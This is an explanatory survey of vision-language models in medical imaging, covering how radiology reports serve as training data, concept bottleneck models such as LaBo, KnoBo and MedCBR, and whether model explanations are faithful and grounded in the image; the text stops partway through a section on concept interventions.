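# Natural language as a tool for interpreting and controlling multimodal models in medical imaging

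## Medical images, written reports and the models that join them

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model trained on images and text together. Some VLMs score how well a sentence fits an image, while others answer written questions about an image. Researchers train medical VLMs largely on scans paired with the reports radiologists wrote to interpret them. Because these models process language, a user can ask for the reasons behind a diagnosis, a researcher can name patterns inside the model, and either can change the output with a written instruction. It is much less clear when the model's stated reasons and the researcher's names describe what the model actually does.

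*GEMeX* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 1.6 million questions about chest X-rays, includes an example in which a model chose the right answer but gave a partly wrong reason. The question asks which regions of an X-ray are abnormal, and the options are the lungs, the heart region, the abdomen and the spine. The reference answer is the first three, because there is fluid around both lungs (a pleural effusion), the heart is enlarged, and a feeding tube is visible in the abdomen. GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, drafted most such questions and answers from radiologists' reports, and radiologists then checked the ones in the test set. A medical vision-language model that Liu and colleagues had trained further on this material picked the right three regions, and its written reason was correct about the heart and the tube. For the lungs, however, it gave "interstitial opacities",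 a haze in the lung tissue itself, instead of fluid outside the lungs, an error that checking only the chosen regions would miss.

### Reports as training data

Radiology suits these methods because hospitals already hold millions of images with an expert's written description attached. *Multimodal Healthcare AI*, by Yildirim, Richardson and colleagues, describes the routine. A clinician requests a scan, a radiographer takes it, and a radiologist examines it and writes a report, usually by dictation. The report typically has a background section with the clinical question, a findings section with the radiologist's observations, and an impression that draws the findings together. Every image needs a report because the report is a legal document in the patient's record.

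Much of the research on chest X-rays relies on one public collection, MIMIC-CXR. *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs with free-text reports* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes its 377,110 images from 227,835 studies, where a study is the set of images that share one report. The roughly 65,000 patients had all come to the emergency department of a Boston hospital between 2011 and 2016. The radiologists who wrote the reports could see a summary of the patient's condition, the reason for the examination and any earlier scans, but a model often gets only one image. In *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathologies in Natural Language*, Kayser, Emde and colleagues (2022) extracted explanatory sentences from these reports. Some of the sentences described a change since a previous scan, which nobody could judge from the single image supplied.

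To train or test a classifier, researchers also need a label for each finding, which they usually get by running software over the report. The usual scheme, which *CLEAR* (2025) sets out, marks each finding as positive, negative, uncertain or unmentioned. The software makes mistakes, especially with negation. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) reproduces a report in which the radiologist concluded "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", but the automatic labeller recorded pneumonia as present.

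Better software would not fix the blanks, because a finding that the report does not mention may be absent from the image, or the radiologist may have seen it and thought it not worth recording. In intensive care, for instance, a doctor who asks whether a tube is in the right place may get a report that describes the tube but does not mention a mildly enlarged heart. Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, compared reports in CheXpert, a similar collection from Stanford, with radiologists' annotations of the images. The reports left out 14 of 32 enlarged hearts (43.8%), 21 of 55 cases of atelectasis, or partial lung collapse (38.2%), and 16 of 142 pleural effusions (11.3%). The first two rates are imprecise because they are based on few cases, but a model trained to reproduce such reports will learn to omit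 the same kinds of findings.

The labels radiologists give a chest X-ray often differ from the labels they give its report. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) had radiologists in Cambridge label 650 X-rays without the reports, and label the reports without the X-rays. Of 794 findings marked present on the images, 469 (59%) were negative in the report labels. Of 618 findings marked present in the reports, 245 (40%) were negative in the image labels. The image labels are not necessarily the correct ones. On atelectasis, the two radiologists who looked at images alone agreed only slightly more than chance would produce (a Cohen's kappa of 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement), whereas their kappas for what the reports stated ranged from 0.80 to 0.94. The radiologist who settled their disagreements attributed many of them to the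 missing clinical history. A report records a doctor's judgement about a patient, which is based partly on information that is not in the image. A model trained on reports can therefore learn to write statements that depend on the clinical history, even when its only input is the image.

### Contrastive models

A contrastive model has two encoders, which are networks that turn an input into a list of numbers, or vector. The image encoder turns an X-ray into a vector $\mathbf{v}$, and the text encoder turns a report into a vector $\mathbf{l}$ of the same length. The model compares them by cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between the two:

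$$S(\mathbf{v},\mathbf{l})=\frac{\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{l}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{l}\rVert}$$

The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Training uses batches of images with their reports. For each image, the contrastive loss measures how far its own report stands out from the others in the batch:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{\exp(S(\mathbf{v},\mathbf{l})/\tau)}{\sum_{\mathbf{l}'}\exp(S(\mathbf{v},\mathbf{l}')/\tau)}$$

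The sum runs over every report in the batch, including the right one, and the temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that controls how much small differences in similarity affect the fraction. In an invented batch of three reports, the right one has a similarity of 0.6 and the others have 0.3 and 0.2. The fraction is about 0.94 and the loss about 0.07 at $\tau=0.1$, compared with about 0.41 and 0.88 at $\tau=1$. Training adjusts both encoders to lower the loss, which moves matching pairs together and mismatched pairs apart. CLIP, the OpenAI model that made the method standard, adds a second term with the roles of image and text exchanged.

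The loss is awkward for radiology because it treats every report except the patient's own as a mismatch, even though reports on healthy chests are nearly interchangeable.

After training, the model can classify images for a finding without any labelled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a few phrases for the finding, such as "persistent atelectasis", and the text encoder converts them to vectors. The score is the highest similarity between the image and any of the phrases. Researchers usually evaluate these scores by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the finding scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Random scoring would give an AUROC of 0.5. Several of the zero-shot models that Fytas and colleagues tested fell below 0.5 for atelectasis and for consolidation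 (air spaces filled with fluid or other material), meaning that images with the finding tended to score lower than images without it. A phrase with an exact meaning for radiologists therefore does not necessarily identify the same finding in the model's vector space.

A current example is MedSigLIP, a Google model with 400 million parameters. It is based on SigLIP, which resembles CLIP but uses a loss that classifies each image–text pair separately as a match or a mismatch. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), Google trained it further on more than 33 million medical image–text pairs. About 32.6 million of these used patches of microscope slides, and the rest included pairs from MIMIC-CXR.

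### Generative models

A generative VLM writes text. Most designs reuse the image encoder of a contrastive model. *Pretraining of Medical Visual Encoders Toward Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes how developers discard the text encoder and connect the image encoder to a large language model. One example is the 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma, which Google built around MedSigLIP.

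1. The image encoder takes an X-ray resized to 896 × 896 pixels and produces vectors that describe its patches.
2. An adapter, a small network also known as a projector, converts these into 256 image tokens. Each is a vector of the same size as those the language model uses for words and parts of words.
3. The image tokens join the tokens of the user's question in one sequence, which goes into the language decoder.
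4. The decoder computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats until the answer is complete.

Inside the decoder, every token in the sequence has a running vector, and the whole set of these is the residual stream. In MedGemma 4B each vector has 2,560 numbers and passes through 34 layers, according to *MedGemma vs GPT-4* (2025). A layer does not replace the vector. It computes an update and adds it:

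$$\mathbf{h}_{k+1}=\mathbf{h}_k+f_k(\mathbf{h}_k,\ldots)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_k$ is a token's vector on entering layer $k$, and the dots stand for the vectors of other tokens, from which the layer can copy information. Information about the image can affect the words only if some layer moves it from the image tokens to the position where the next word is predicted. The design does not guarantee that this happens. If the question and the words so far are enough to predict a likely continuation, the decoder can produce one using little information from the X-ray. Researchers also look for internal features to name in the residual stream, and they intervene there because adding a vector changes everything computed afterwards.

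Developers have since extended the design to three-dimensional scans. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a version that takes up to 85 slices of a CT or MRI scan (21,760 image tokens) in a single query. Google left the image encoder frozen and trained only the decoder on the new material. This small model scored 27.2 on RadGraph F1 for writing chest X-ray reports, against 20.8 for Gemini 3 Pro, Google's general-purpose model. RadGraph F1 measures overlap with the findings in the radiologist's report. Part of MedGemma's lead may come from similar wording, because the measure is sensitive to phrasing and the model's training data included MIMIC-CXR reports. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher at classifying five conditions on CheXpert images, 51.2 to 48.2.

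Researchers are still revising how the image encoder and the language model are joined. *Pretraining of Medical Visual Encoders Toward Multi-modal Large Language Models* proposes MedMLIP, which trains the image encoder by having a frozen language model write reports from its output, so that the encoder learns to produce output a language model can use. However, training on report writing mainly rewards the encoder for capturing the general content of an image and can suppress fine local detail.

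### Explaining a model and controlling it

*Language as interface to medical image representation learning*, an Oxford thesis (Kayser, 2025), discusses language both as training material and as the medium through which a system communicates its decisions to users. Words can also change what a model does after training, so it helps to distinguish explanation from control.

Explaining a model means putting into words what produced its output. The words may be built into the model's design. A concept bottleneck model, for example, is a classifier that scores named findings and computes the diagnosis from those scores. Researchers can also use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks up the residual stream into features, and name the features afterwards. Or the model may explain its own prediction in natural language. Controlling a model means changing its output, for example by rewording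 the prompt or by turning a named feature up or down.

Interpreting a model and controlling it are linked because an explanation implies how the model's answer should change under intervention. Suppose a model answers "pneumonia" and gives a consolidation in the right lower lung as its reason. If that is the real reason, removing the consolidation should change the answer or at least lower its probability. An experimenter can remove it from the image, the model's written reasoning or its internal state. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) edits the region that experts marked on an X-ray, and judges explanations only on cases where the edit shows that the region drives the model's prediction. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) instead alters the written reasoning to test whether the answer depends on it.

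In such tests, an unchanged answer proves little if the X-ray shows other signs of pneumonia or if the edit left traces of the sign it was meant to remove. A changed answer shows that the finding mattered, but other features may have mattered too.

### Four properties of an explanation

*Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to a reader. *Faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers were confusing the two, and that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Models are usually trained to explain themselves by imitating radiologists' reasons, which can lead to such explanations. Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira (2026) point out in *WeNLEX* that a model trained this way learns what radiologists would write, whether or not it reached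 its own prediction that way. When the prediction is wrong, what radiologists would write is unlikely to match how the model reached it.

An explanation is *factually correct* if its statements about the image and the patient are true. An answer or statement is *visually grounded* if it depends on the relevant evidence in the image.

In the GEMeX case, the model's reason, "interstitial opacities", is plausible because radiologists use such phrases, but it is factually wrong. It may still be faithful, if the model mistook the fluid for a haze in the lung and chose "lungs" for that reason. The model may instead have guessed, since Liu and colleagues deliberately kept healthy X-rays to about an eighth of the test images, which makes "lungs" a good guess without looking at the image. If so, its reason was unfaithful and its correct answer had no visual grounding. Replacing the X-ray with a healthy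 one would help to distinguish these possibilities.

Faithfulness is the hardest of the four to establish because nobody can observe the decision process directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers have to rely on proxies, whose results can differ between tasks and models. Omission is a particular problem because a text can be entirely true and still leave out what mattered to the decision. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) removed single objects from non-medical images and found that written reasoning sometimes failed to mention an object whose removal had greatly shifted the prediction.

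Visual grounding is easier to test, but accuracy alone is a poor measure of it. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) put 2,548 yes-or-no questions to eight systems. A medical model that received only the text of the questions got 55.3% right, a higher score than two of the systems that also received the X-ray. One of the systems answered "yes" whatever the image. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on cases with the finding and the accuracy on cases without it, reveals this because a model that always answers "yes" scores exactly 50%, however common the finding is. Visual grounding is also weak in larger and newer models. *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) digitally erased findings from medical images and found that nine leading VLMs still reported between 41.1% and 61.6% of the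 erased findings.

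## Diagnosing through findings written in words

When a model reports that a breast mass is probably cancer, a clinician will want to know which findings led to that result. One way to show this is to have the model score the findings first, then calculate the diagnosis from the scores. A contrastive model suits this approach because it can compare an image with any sentence, so developers can write the findings in ordinary radiological language.

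### Scoring an image against sentences

A similarity score is hard to interpret on its own because no fixed value separates "present" from "absent". CheXzero, a chest X-ray model from 2022, avoids the problem by using two prompts for each disease. As the survey *CLIP in Medical Imaging* (2023) describes, one prompt might be "Pneumothorax" (air around the lung) and the other "no Pneumothorax". If $s_+$ is the image's similarity to the positive prompt and $s_-$ its similarity to the negative one, the usual conversion to a probability is

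$$P=\frac{\exp(s_+/\tau)}{\exp(s_+/\tau)+\exp(s_-/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is again the temperature. With invented similarities of 0.30 and 0.25 and $\tau=0.1$, the probability of pneumothorax is about 0.62. The user gets a disease and a number, but no reasons.

*Xplainer* (2023) explains its diagnoses by replacing the disease prompt with several observations, drafted by ChatGPT, that a radiologist would look for on the X-ray. The contrastive model estimates a probability for each observation, and the joint probability determines the estimate for the disease. A reader can therefore check every number that went into the diagnosis. However, some signs are much stronger evidence than others, and a joint probability does not take that into account. *Towards Concept-based Interpretability of Skin Lesion Diagnosis using Vision-Language Models* (2023) weights the signs by multiplying each similarity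 score by a coefficient for melanoma, then adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold.

These methods depend on how accurately the model scores each finding. In *Auditable CT phenotyping through report-derived radiological observations*, Wu, Witschey and colleagues (2026) trained a contrastive model on CT scans and reports from 38,317 patients and tested it with prompts for the presence and absence of each finding. The model's mean AUROC over 18 chest findings was 0.749 on held-out scans from one of the training collections and 0.689 on scans from a different source. They also compared the scores with the volume of abnormal tissue outlined by experts. The correlation was 0.58 for consolidation but only 0.17 for lung nodules, so a high score for "nodule" is weak evidence of nodule volume. Rewording a prompt can also change the score.

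### The concept bottleneck

Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model (CBM) in 2020. It has two parts:

$$\hat{y}=f(g(x))$$

Here $x$ is the image, $g$ is a network that produces one score for each named concept, and $f$ computes the prediction $\hat{y}$ from those scores. Developers usually make $f$ linear so that people can read its weights. The scores are the bottleneck because $f$ receives nothing else about the image.

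A hypothetical model uses three concepts to assess a breast mass on ultrasound. A spiculated margin has spikes radiating from the mass and suggests cancer. Posterior shadowing, a dark band behind a mass that blocks the sound, also raises suspicion. A circumscribed margin is smooth and sharply defined, which suggests a benign mass.

| Concept | Score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiculated margin | 0.9 | +2.5 | +2.25 |
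| Posterior shadowing | 0.7 | +1.0 | +0.70 |
| Circumscribed margin | 0.1 | −2.0 | −0.20 |
| Constant | | | −1.50 |
| **Total** | | | **+1.25** |

The logistic function turns the total into a probability:

$$P(\text{malignant})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-1.25}}\approx 0.78$$

The calculation itself is the explanation for the diagnosis. The spiculated margin contributed most. If its score were 0, the total would be −1.0 and the probability 0.27. A clinician who disagrees with a score can change it and see how this affects the diagnosis.

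Only $f$ is transparent in this way. The concept scorer $g$ is still a neural network, and its score for "spiculated margin" may depend on something other than spikes, including diagnostic information outside the named concept (leakage). A CBM's explanation therefore faithfully describes how the scores produced the diagnosis, but separate evidence is needed to show that the scores measure the named findings.

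Training $g$ in the original CBM required someone to label every concept on the training images, and few medical datasets have such labels. CBMs were also often less accurate than unrestricted networks.

### Doing without concept labels

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, addressed both problems by starting from a network that somebody had already trained. For each concept they took 50 pairs of images, with and without the concept, which could come from a different dataset. They ran the images through the network and trained a linear classifier to separate the two groups of vectors. The direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary is the concept vector $\mathbf{c}_i$. A new image with vector $\mathbf{v}$ then gets the score

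$$g_i(x)=\frac{\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{c}_i}{\lVert\mathbf{c}_i\rVert^2}$$

for concept $i$, and a linear predictor with few non-zero weights computes the diagnosis from the scores.

They tried this on HAM10000, a collection of magnified photographs of skin lesions, using eight dermatological concepts from another dataset. The original network separated malignant from benign lesions with an AUROC of 0.963, and the bottleneck version reached 0.947. Its weights made medical sense; for example, a "blue-whitish veil" and "irregular streaks" counted towards malignancy, while "regular streaks" counted against it. The drop was larger on images from another collection, ISIC, where the AUROC fell from 0.821 to 0.736.

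To recover the lost accuracy, Yuksekgonul and colleagues added a second predictor that reads the image vector directly:

$$\hat{y}=f(g(x))+r(\mathbf{v})$$

This hybrid scored 0.962 on HAM10000 and 0.801 on ISIC. The improvement on ISIC must come from information that the eight concepts do not capture, so the concept weights explain only part of the hybrid's output. In the authors' analysis on other data, the extra term mostly corrected wrong predictions and left confident predictions unchanged. They acknowledge, however, that the term may dominate when the concepts are inadequate.

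The same work also showed how to obtain concept vectors without example images, by using a contrastive model's text encoder to turn a phrase such as "stripes" into a vector. On CIFAR-100, a set of everyday pictures in 100 classes, this raised the bottleneck's accuracy from 52.0% to 60.0%, partly because words made it easy to add many more concepts. The paper did not test the method on skin lesions, and it cautions that CLIP represents specialised concepts such as blue-whitish veils less reliably.

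People still had to choose the concepts. *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to choose them instead. Its method, LaBo, works in four steps.

1. GPT-3 writes 500 sentences about each class, and a smaller language model cuts them into short phrases. String matching removes the name of the class, which would give away the answer.
2. A selection procedure keeps, by default, 50 phrases per class.
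3. CLIP scores each image against each phrase by the dot product of their vectors.
4. A linear layer learns how much each phrase should count towards each class. Before training, it gives extra weight to the phrases GPT-3 wrote for that class.

The selection in step 2 maximises

$$F(K)=\alpha\sum_{p\in K}D(p)+\beta\sum_{a\in A}\max_{p\in K}\,\mathrm{sim}(a,p)$$

where $A$ holds all the candidate phrases for a class and $K$ the ones that the procedure keeps. The quantity $D(p)$ is high when a phrase matches images of a few classes much better than the rest. With two classes, a phrase that matches both equally has a $D$ of −0.69, whereas a phrase whose matches divide 90 to 10 has a $D$ of −0.33. The second sum rewards coverage, because it is high when every candidate phrase has a close relative among those kept, as measured by the cosine similarity of their text vectors (sim). The constants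 $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the two sums.

Yang and colleagues compared LaBo with a linear probe, which classifies the image vector directly, without concepts. On 11 datasets, most of them everyday photographs, LaBo averaged 63.4% accuracy and the probe 51.7% when each class had a single training image. With all the training images, LaBo was slightly behind, at 85.7% compared with 87.4%. GPT-3's descriptions evidently helped most when labelled data was scarce.

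The human evaluation was much less favourable. On average, annotators judged that a phrase described only 14.1% of the ten images CLIP scored highest for it. With randomly chosen phrases, the figure was 22.5%, so choosing phrases for their usefulness to the classifier made their scores harder to relate to their meaning. Low-resolution pictures in some of the datasets partly explain the low figures. The phrases for skin lesions had other weaknesses. "Dark brown or black in color" was among the top three for melanoma, and nearly the same phrase was among the top three for ordinary moles. A top phrase for dermatofibroma, a harmless skin nodule, was "generally not painful", which a photograph cannot show.

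Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Bottleneck with Visual Concept Filtering for Explainable Medical Image Classification*, tried to remove such phrases automatically. They reasoned that a phrase about appearance should fit some images much better than others, so they ranked phrases by the standard deviation of their CLIP scores over a set of unlabelled images. The lowest-ranked phrases included "considered to be low-risk" and "may not become apparent for years". The filter was imperfect, as it ranked "nose, ears, lips, and hands" among the top five.

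On HAM10000 with one training image per class, the filter raised LaBo's accuracy from 36.5% to 53.2%. With the full training set it made almost no difference (80.8% to 81.0%, against 82.5% for a linear probe). CLIP gives every phrase a score, and with enough training data a linear layer can use those scores whether or not the phrases describe anything visible. Without the filter, the most influential phrase for the correct class on one image of basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, was a remark that early detection can help prevent skin cancer. Good accuracy is therefore not evidence that the scores measure what the phrases describe.

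### Concepts from medical literature

Medical knowledge can inform either the model that scores the concepts or the choice of concepts. MONET (medical concept retriever) brings it into the scoring model. *MONET helps paint a clearer picture of medical AI systems* (University of Washington, 2024) describes how researchers at the university and at Stanford trained a CLIP-style model on more than 100,000 dermatological images with text from PubMed articles and medical textbooks. The model scores images for terms such as "ulcer", "asymmetrical" and "dome-shaped". Board-certified dermatologists checked the results, and MONET performed comparably to models trained on small sets of images with concept labels. Its scores can serve as the concept layer of a CBM when nobody has labelled the images.

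Findings written in words can also expose problems in a dataset before anyone trains a classifier on it. An analysis of more than 70,000 images in the ISIC collection with MONET found that lesions next to an orange sticker were mostly benign, probably because dermatologists often used the stickers on children, whose lesions tend to be harmless. A classifier trained on these images could learn to treat a sticker as a sign that a lesion is benign.

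*A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (Yang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) introduced KnoBo ("knowledge-enhanced bottlenecks"), which changed how concepts are chosen in order to reduce reliance on accidental patterns like the stickers. The team, which included some of LaBo's developers, first searched 5.5 million PubMed articles for passages about each disease. GPT-4 read the passages and proposed concepts as questions, such as "Is there ground-glass opacity?" (a hazy area in the lung). Each concept then became the query for another search, until there were 150 concepts. Every concept comes with the passage that inspired it, so a doctor can look up its origin.

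To recognise the concepts in chest X-rays, the team trained a small classifier for each one. They used a language model to label each report in MIMIC-CXR by whether it implied the concept, and trained the classifiers on these labels. No such reports exist for skin lesions, so the team used captions written by GPT-4V, a model that accepts images, instead.

KnoBo also restricts the weights in the final layer. A language model states for each disease and concept whether the link should be positive (+1) or negative (−1), and training adds a penalty for departing from these signs:

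$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}}=\frac{1}{N\,N_C}\,\lVert\tanh(\mathbf{W})-\mathbf{W}_{\text{prior}}\rVert_1$$

Here $\mathbf{W}$ holds the learned weights for $N$ classes and $N_C$ concepts, $\mathbf{W}_{\text{prior}}$ holds the expected signs, and $\tanh$ maps each weight to a value between −1 and 1. If "ground-glass opacity" should count towards a respiratory infection, the penalty before averaging is 0.04 for a weight of +2 and 1.96 for a weight of −2.

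The test was deliberately harsh. In one dataset, all the training X-rays with the disease came from one sex and all those without it came from the other, and the test images reversed the pattern. A model that had learned to recognise sex instead of disease would get nearly everything wrong. Across five such X-ray datasets, based on sex, age, race, body position and hospital source, a fine-tuned vision network scored 96.7% when the pattern held and 17.0% when it was reversed. KnoBo scored 89.7% when it held and 58.8% when it was reversed. On skin lesions, the network fell from 95.6% to 47.6%, and KnoBo from 86.0% to 70.5%.

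These figures show that KnoBo was misled less than the vision network, but they don't show that it detects disease reliably. Both classes were equally common, so guessing would score 50%. When the diseased and healthy X-rays came from different collections, the vision network scored 0.1% after the reversal and KnoBo scored 52.3%. On skin datasets with no planted pattern, KnoBo was less accurate than the network, at 78.1% versus 84.3%.

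The medical literature contributed little to the improvement. Averaged over all the X-ray datasets, KnoBo scored 73.7% with concepts from PubMed, 72.4% with concepts from textbooks and 72.9% with concepts GPT-4 proposed without any reference text. How well the concepts were recognised mattered more than their source, since replacing the report-trained classifiers with CLIP similarity scores lowered the average to 69.9%. Two medical students who rated samples of the X-ray concepts found those from PubMed slightly harder to verify in an image than GPT-4's unaided suggestions (2.77 against 3.03 on a four-point scale).

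### Real findings that are the wrong evidence

A list of concepts fixed in advance can leave out something important. The concepts that experts define may also be irrelevant to the task or too coarse, which MIT's *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* (2026) gives as a motive for newer CBM research. Wu and colleagues instead extracted 376,194 distinct observations from the reports of the patients in their CT study. Their system, ACT, represents a scan as a weighted sum of the text vectors for all these observations, with weights based on the scan's similarity to each one. They trained a linear classifier on this representation for each of 221 diagnoses in patients' electronic records. They could then rank the observations by how closely the direction of each one's text vector matched the classifier's weights.

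Many of the top-ranked observations were not valid evidence for the diagnosis. Only 97 different phrases ranked first across the 221 diagnoses. A phrase about calcium deposits in the aorta and coronary arteries ranked first for 20 diagnoses, including osteoporosis, urinary tract infection and major depressive disorder. The paper suggests that this phrase stands in for age and general cardiovascular disease. Another phrase, about widened bile ducts, ranked first for 15 diagnoses, including dependence on a ventilator. The rankings were sensible for some diseases. For example, the top observations for bronchiectasis (permanently widened airways) described widened airways.

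This differs from the problem with LaBo's phrases. Radiologists do report calcified arteries, and the scan may well show them, but they do not indicate a urinary infection. A CBM with correct concept scores could have the same fault, though the fault would be visible in its weights.

Wu and colleagues then wrote rules that limited each classifier to observations with a direct or recognised link to its diagnosis. The heart failure classifier, for example, could still use fluid around the lungs. A typical restricted list contained 1,744 observations, less than half a percent of the total. The mean AUROC for the 86 diagnoses in this test was 0.751, compared with 0.741 for the full list. Accuracy fell for 31 of them, but on average the classifiers did no worse without the questionable observations. The ranking describes a classifier as a whole, so it does not show that calcified arteries decided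 the result for any particular patient.

### MedCBR: a diagnosis with a written narrative

Radiologists reading breast images interpret findings together, using BI-RADS, a standard guideline that defines terms for findings and sets out how combinations of them translate into categories of cancer risk. Harmanani, Long and colleagues (2026) argue in *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* that a list of separate concept scores loses this context, and that the concept labels themselves are often noisy or incomplete. Their system, MedCBR, uses the guideline in both the training text and a written explanation.

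In the first stage, a large vision-language model receives the image, the concepts that experts marked as present, the diagnosis and the BI-RADS reporting guideline. It writes a short report that describes the findings and what they imply. The team had first supplied only the image, which produced fluent reports with frequent errors. Adding the guideline improved the style but left factual mistakes, so they added the expert labels. A radiologist reviewed every report.

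The second stage trains a CLIP model on the images and these reports with a loss in three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}+\mu\,\mathcal{L}_{y}+\nu\,\mathcal{L}_{c}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}$ is the contrastive loss, $\mathcal{L}_y$ penalises wrong diagnoses, and $\mathcal{L}_c$ penalises wrong concept scores. The weights $\lambda$, $\mu$ and $\nu$ set their relative importance. Because the people who wrote the reports knew the diagnosis, the contrastive loss also gives the image encoder some information about which lesions are cancers.

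In the third stage, a language model trained for step-by-step reasoning writes the narrative without access to the image. Its prompt contains the predicted diagnosis, the concepts that scored at least 50% and a BI-RADS guideline on what each concept implies. The model has to interpret the concepts, compare them with the diagnosis, assign a BI-RADS category and recommend a follow-up.

Harmanani and colleagues tested MedCBR on two public collections with confirmed diagnoses. BUS-BRA has 1,875 breast ultrasound images from 1,064 patients, and a radiologist labelled 15 concepts on them for the project. The team also used about 3,500 cropped images of lesions from CBIS-DDSM, a mammography collection. The table gives AUROCs as percentages.

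| Model | Diagnosis computed from | BUS-BRA | CBIS-DDSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | Concept scores | 60.0 | 70.0 |
| Original CBM | Concept scores | 84.8 | 79.6 |
| CLIP, no concepts | Image vector | 93.5 | 82.4 |
| CLIP with strict bottleneck | Concept scores | 91.8 | 81.8 |
| Same, plus guideline-based reports | Concept scores | 92.0 | 83.1 |
| CLIP predicting concepts and diagnosis side by side | Image vector | 93.6 | 83.2 |
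| MedCBR (same, plus guideline-based reports) | Image vector | **94.2** | **84.0** |

The label-free CBM, which takes its concepts from a language model and needs no expert labels, was not far above chance on breast ultrasound. Harmanani and colleagues found that concepts from GPT were often redundant or noisy. Doing without expert concept labels had worked tolerably on everyday photographs, but on breast ultrasound the labels helped a great deal.

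A strict bottleneck lowered scores by 1.7 points on ultrasound and 0.6 on mammograms. The drop was far larger on a test with 200 species of bird, where accuracy fell from 85.7% to 67.0%. Fifteen BI-RADS concepts apparently contain most of the information needed to tell benign from malignant masses, which is unsurprising because radiologists developed the vocabulary for that purpose. MedCBR's lead over plain CLIP is also small. On ultrasound it is 0.7 points, less than the standard deviation of 1.2 points between CLIP's runs.

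MedCBR avoids the cost of the bottleneck by not having one. Writing $\mathbf{v}$ for the image vector, its outputs are

$$\hat{y}=q(\mathbf{v}),\qquad \hat{c}=g(\mathbf{v}),\qquad \mathcal{E}=\mathcal{R}(\hat{y},\hat{c},\mathcal{G})$$

where $q$ is the diagnosis head, $g$ gives the concept scores $\hat{c}$, and the reasoning model $\mathcal{R}$ writes the narrative $\mathcal{E}$ with the help of the guideline $\mathcal{G}$. In the original CBM the diagnosis is a function of the concept scores. Here $\hat{c}$ does not appear in the formula for $\hat{y}$ at all. The diagnosis head reads the image vector directly, and the narrative comes after the decision. The prompt even tells the reasoning model to explain the concepts "Assuming the diagnosis is correct".

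The diagnosis can draw on visual signs missing from the 15 concepts, and the explanation takes the form clinicians use, with a risk category and a next step. The concept scores and the diagnosis will often agree, because both come from the same vector, which was trained for both, but the narrative can reveal when they disagree. In one of the bird examples, the model had wrongly identified a winter wren as a house wren, and the reasoning model's narrative listed a hooked bill and red underparts as inconsistent with the guidebook's description.

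MedCBR's narratives do not faithfully describe how it reaches a diagnosis. Its reasoning model receives the diagnosis and then generates a justification for it. In one of the ultrasound cases, MedCBR correctly classified a mass as benign despite its microlobulated margin (a suspicious edge with small scallops). The narrative attributed the diagnosis to the other findings, described as less suspicious and consistent with a fibroadenoma, a common benign tumour, but the diagnosis head never weighed those findings. The reasoning model can also justify a wrong diagnosis. When MedCBR mistook a benign lesion on a mammogram for cancer, the narrative described the regular shape as favouring a benign lesion but not ruling out malignancy.

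A radiologist rated the narratives for 20 cases without knowing the true diagnoses. On ultrasound, MedCBR scored 95.4% for interpreting individual concepts correctly, 98.3% for combining them coherently and 86.0% for assigning the right BI-RADS category. MedGemma, which received the image and the guideline but no concept scores, scored higher, at 100%, 100% and 99%, but it detected only 35.0% of the cancers, compared with MedCBR's 82.5%. Harmanani and colleagues suspect that a model that interprets the image poorly may produce coherent narratives more easily, because it can name whichever findings fit together. The ratings measure whether a narrative follows the guideline, which is close to measuring plausibility, and they cannot show whether the reasons it gives produced the diagnosis.

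The difference matters when a clinician corrects an error. In the invented ultrasound example, changing the score for "spiculated margin" from 0.9 to 0 lowered the probability of cancer from 0.78 to 0.27. In MedCBR, the same correction would change the list of findings the reasoning model writes about, but the probability of cancer would not change.

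## Correcting a model's findings by hand, and what leaks past them

Researchers use the term concept intervention for correcting a finding in a concept bottleneck model (CBM). The clinician replaces the model's score for a finding with the right value, usually 1 for present or 0 for absent, and the model recalculates the probability without retraining.

In the invented breast-ultrasound example, the model scored posterior shadowing at 0.7 and put the probability of cancer at 0.78. Suppose the radiologist sees no shadowing and sets the score to 0. In a linear final layer, the total changes by the concept's weight $w_j$ times the difference between the true value $c_j$ and the model's score $\hat{c}_j$:

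$$w_j\,(c_j-\hat{c}_j)=1.0\times(0-0.7)=-0.70$$

The total falls from 1.25 to 0.55, and the probability of cancer falls to 0.63.

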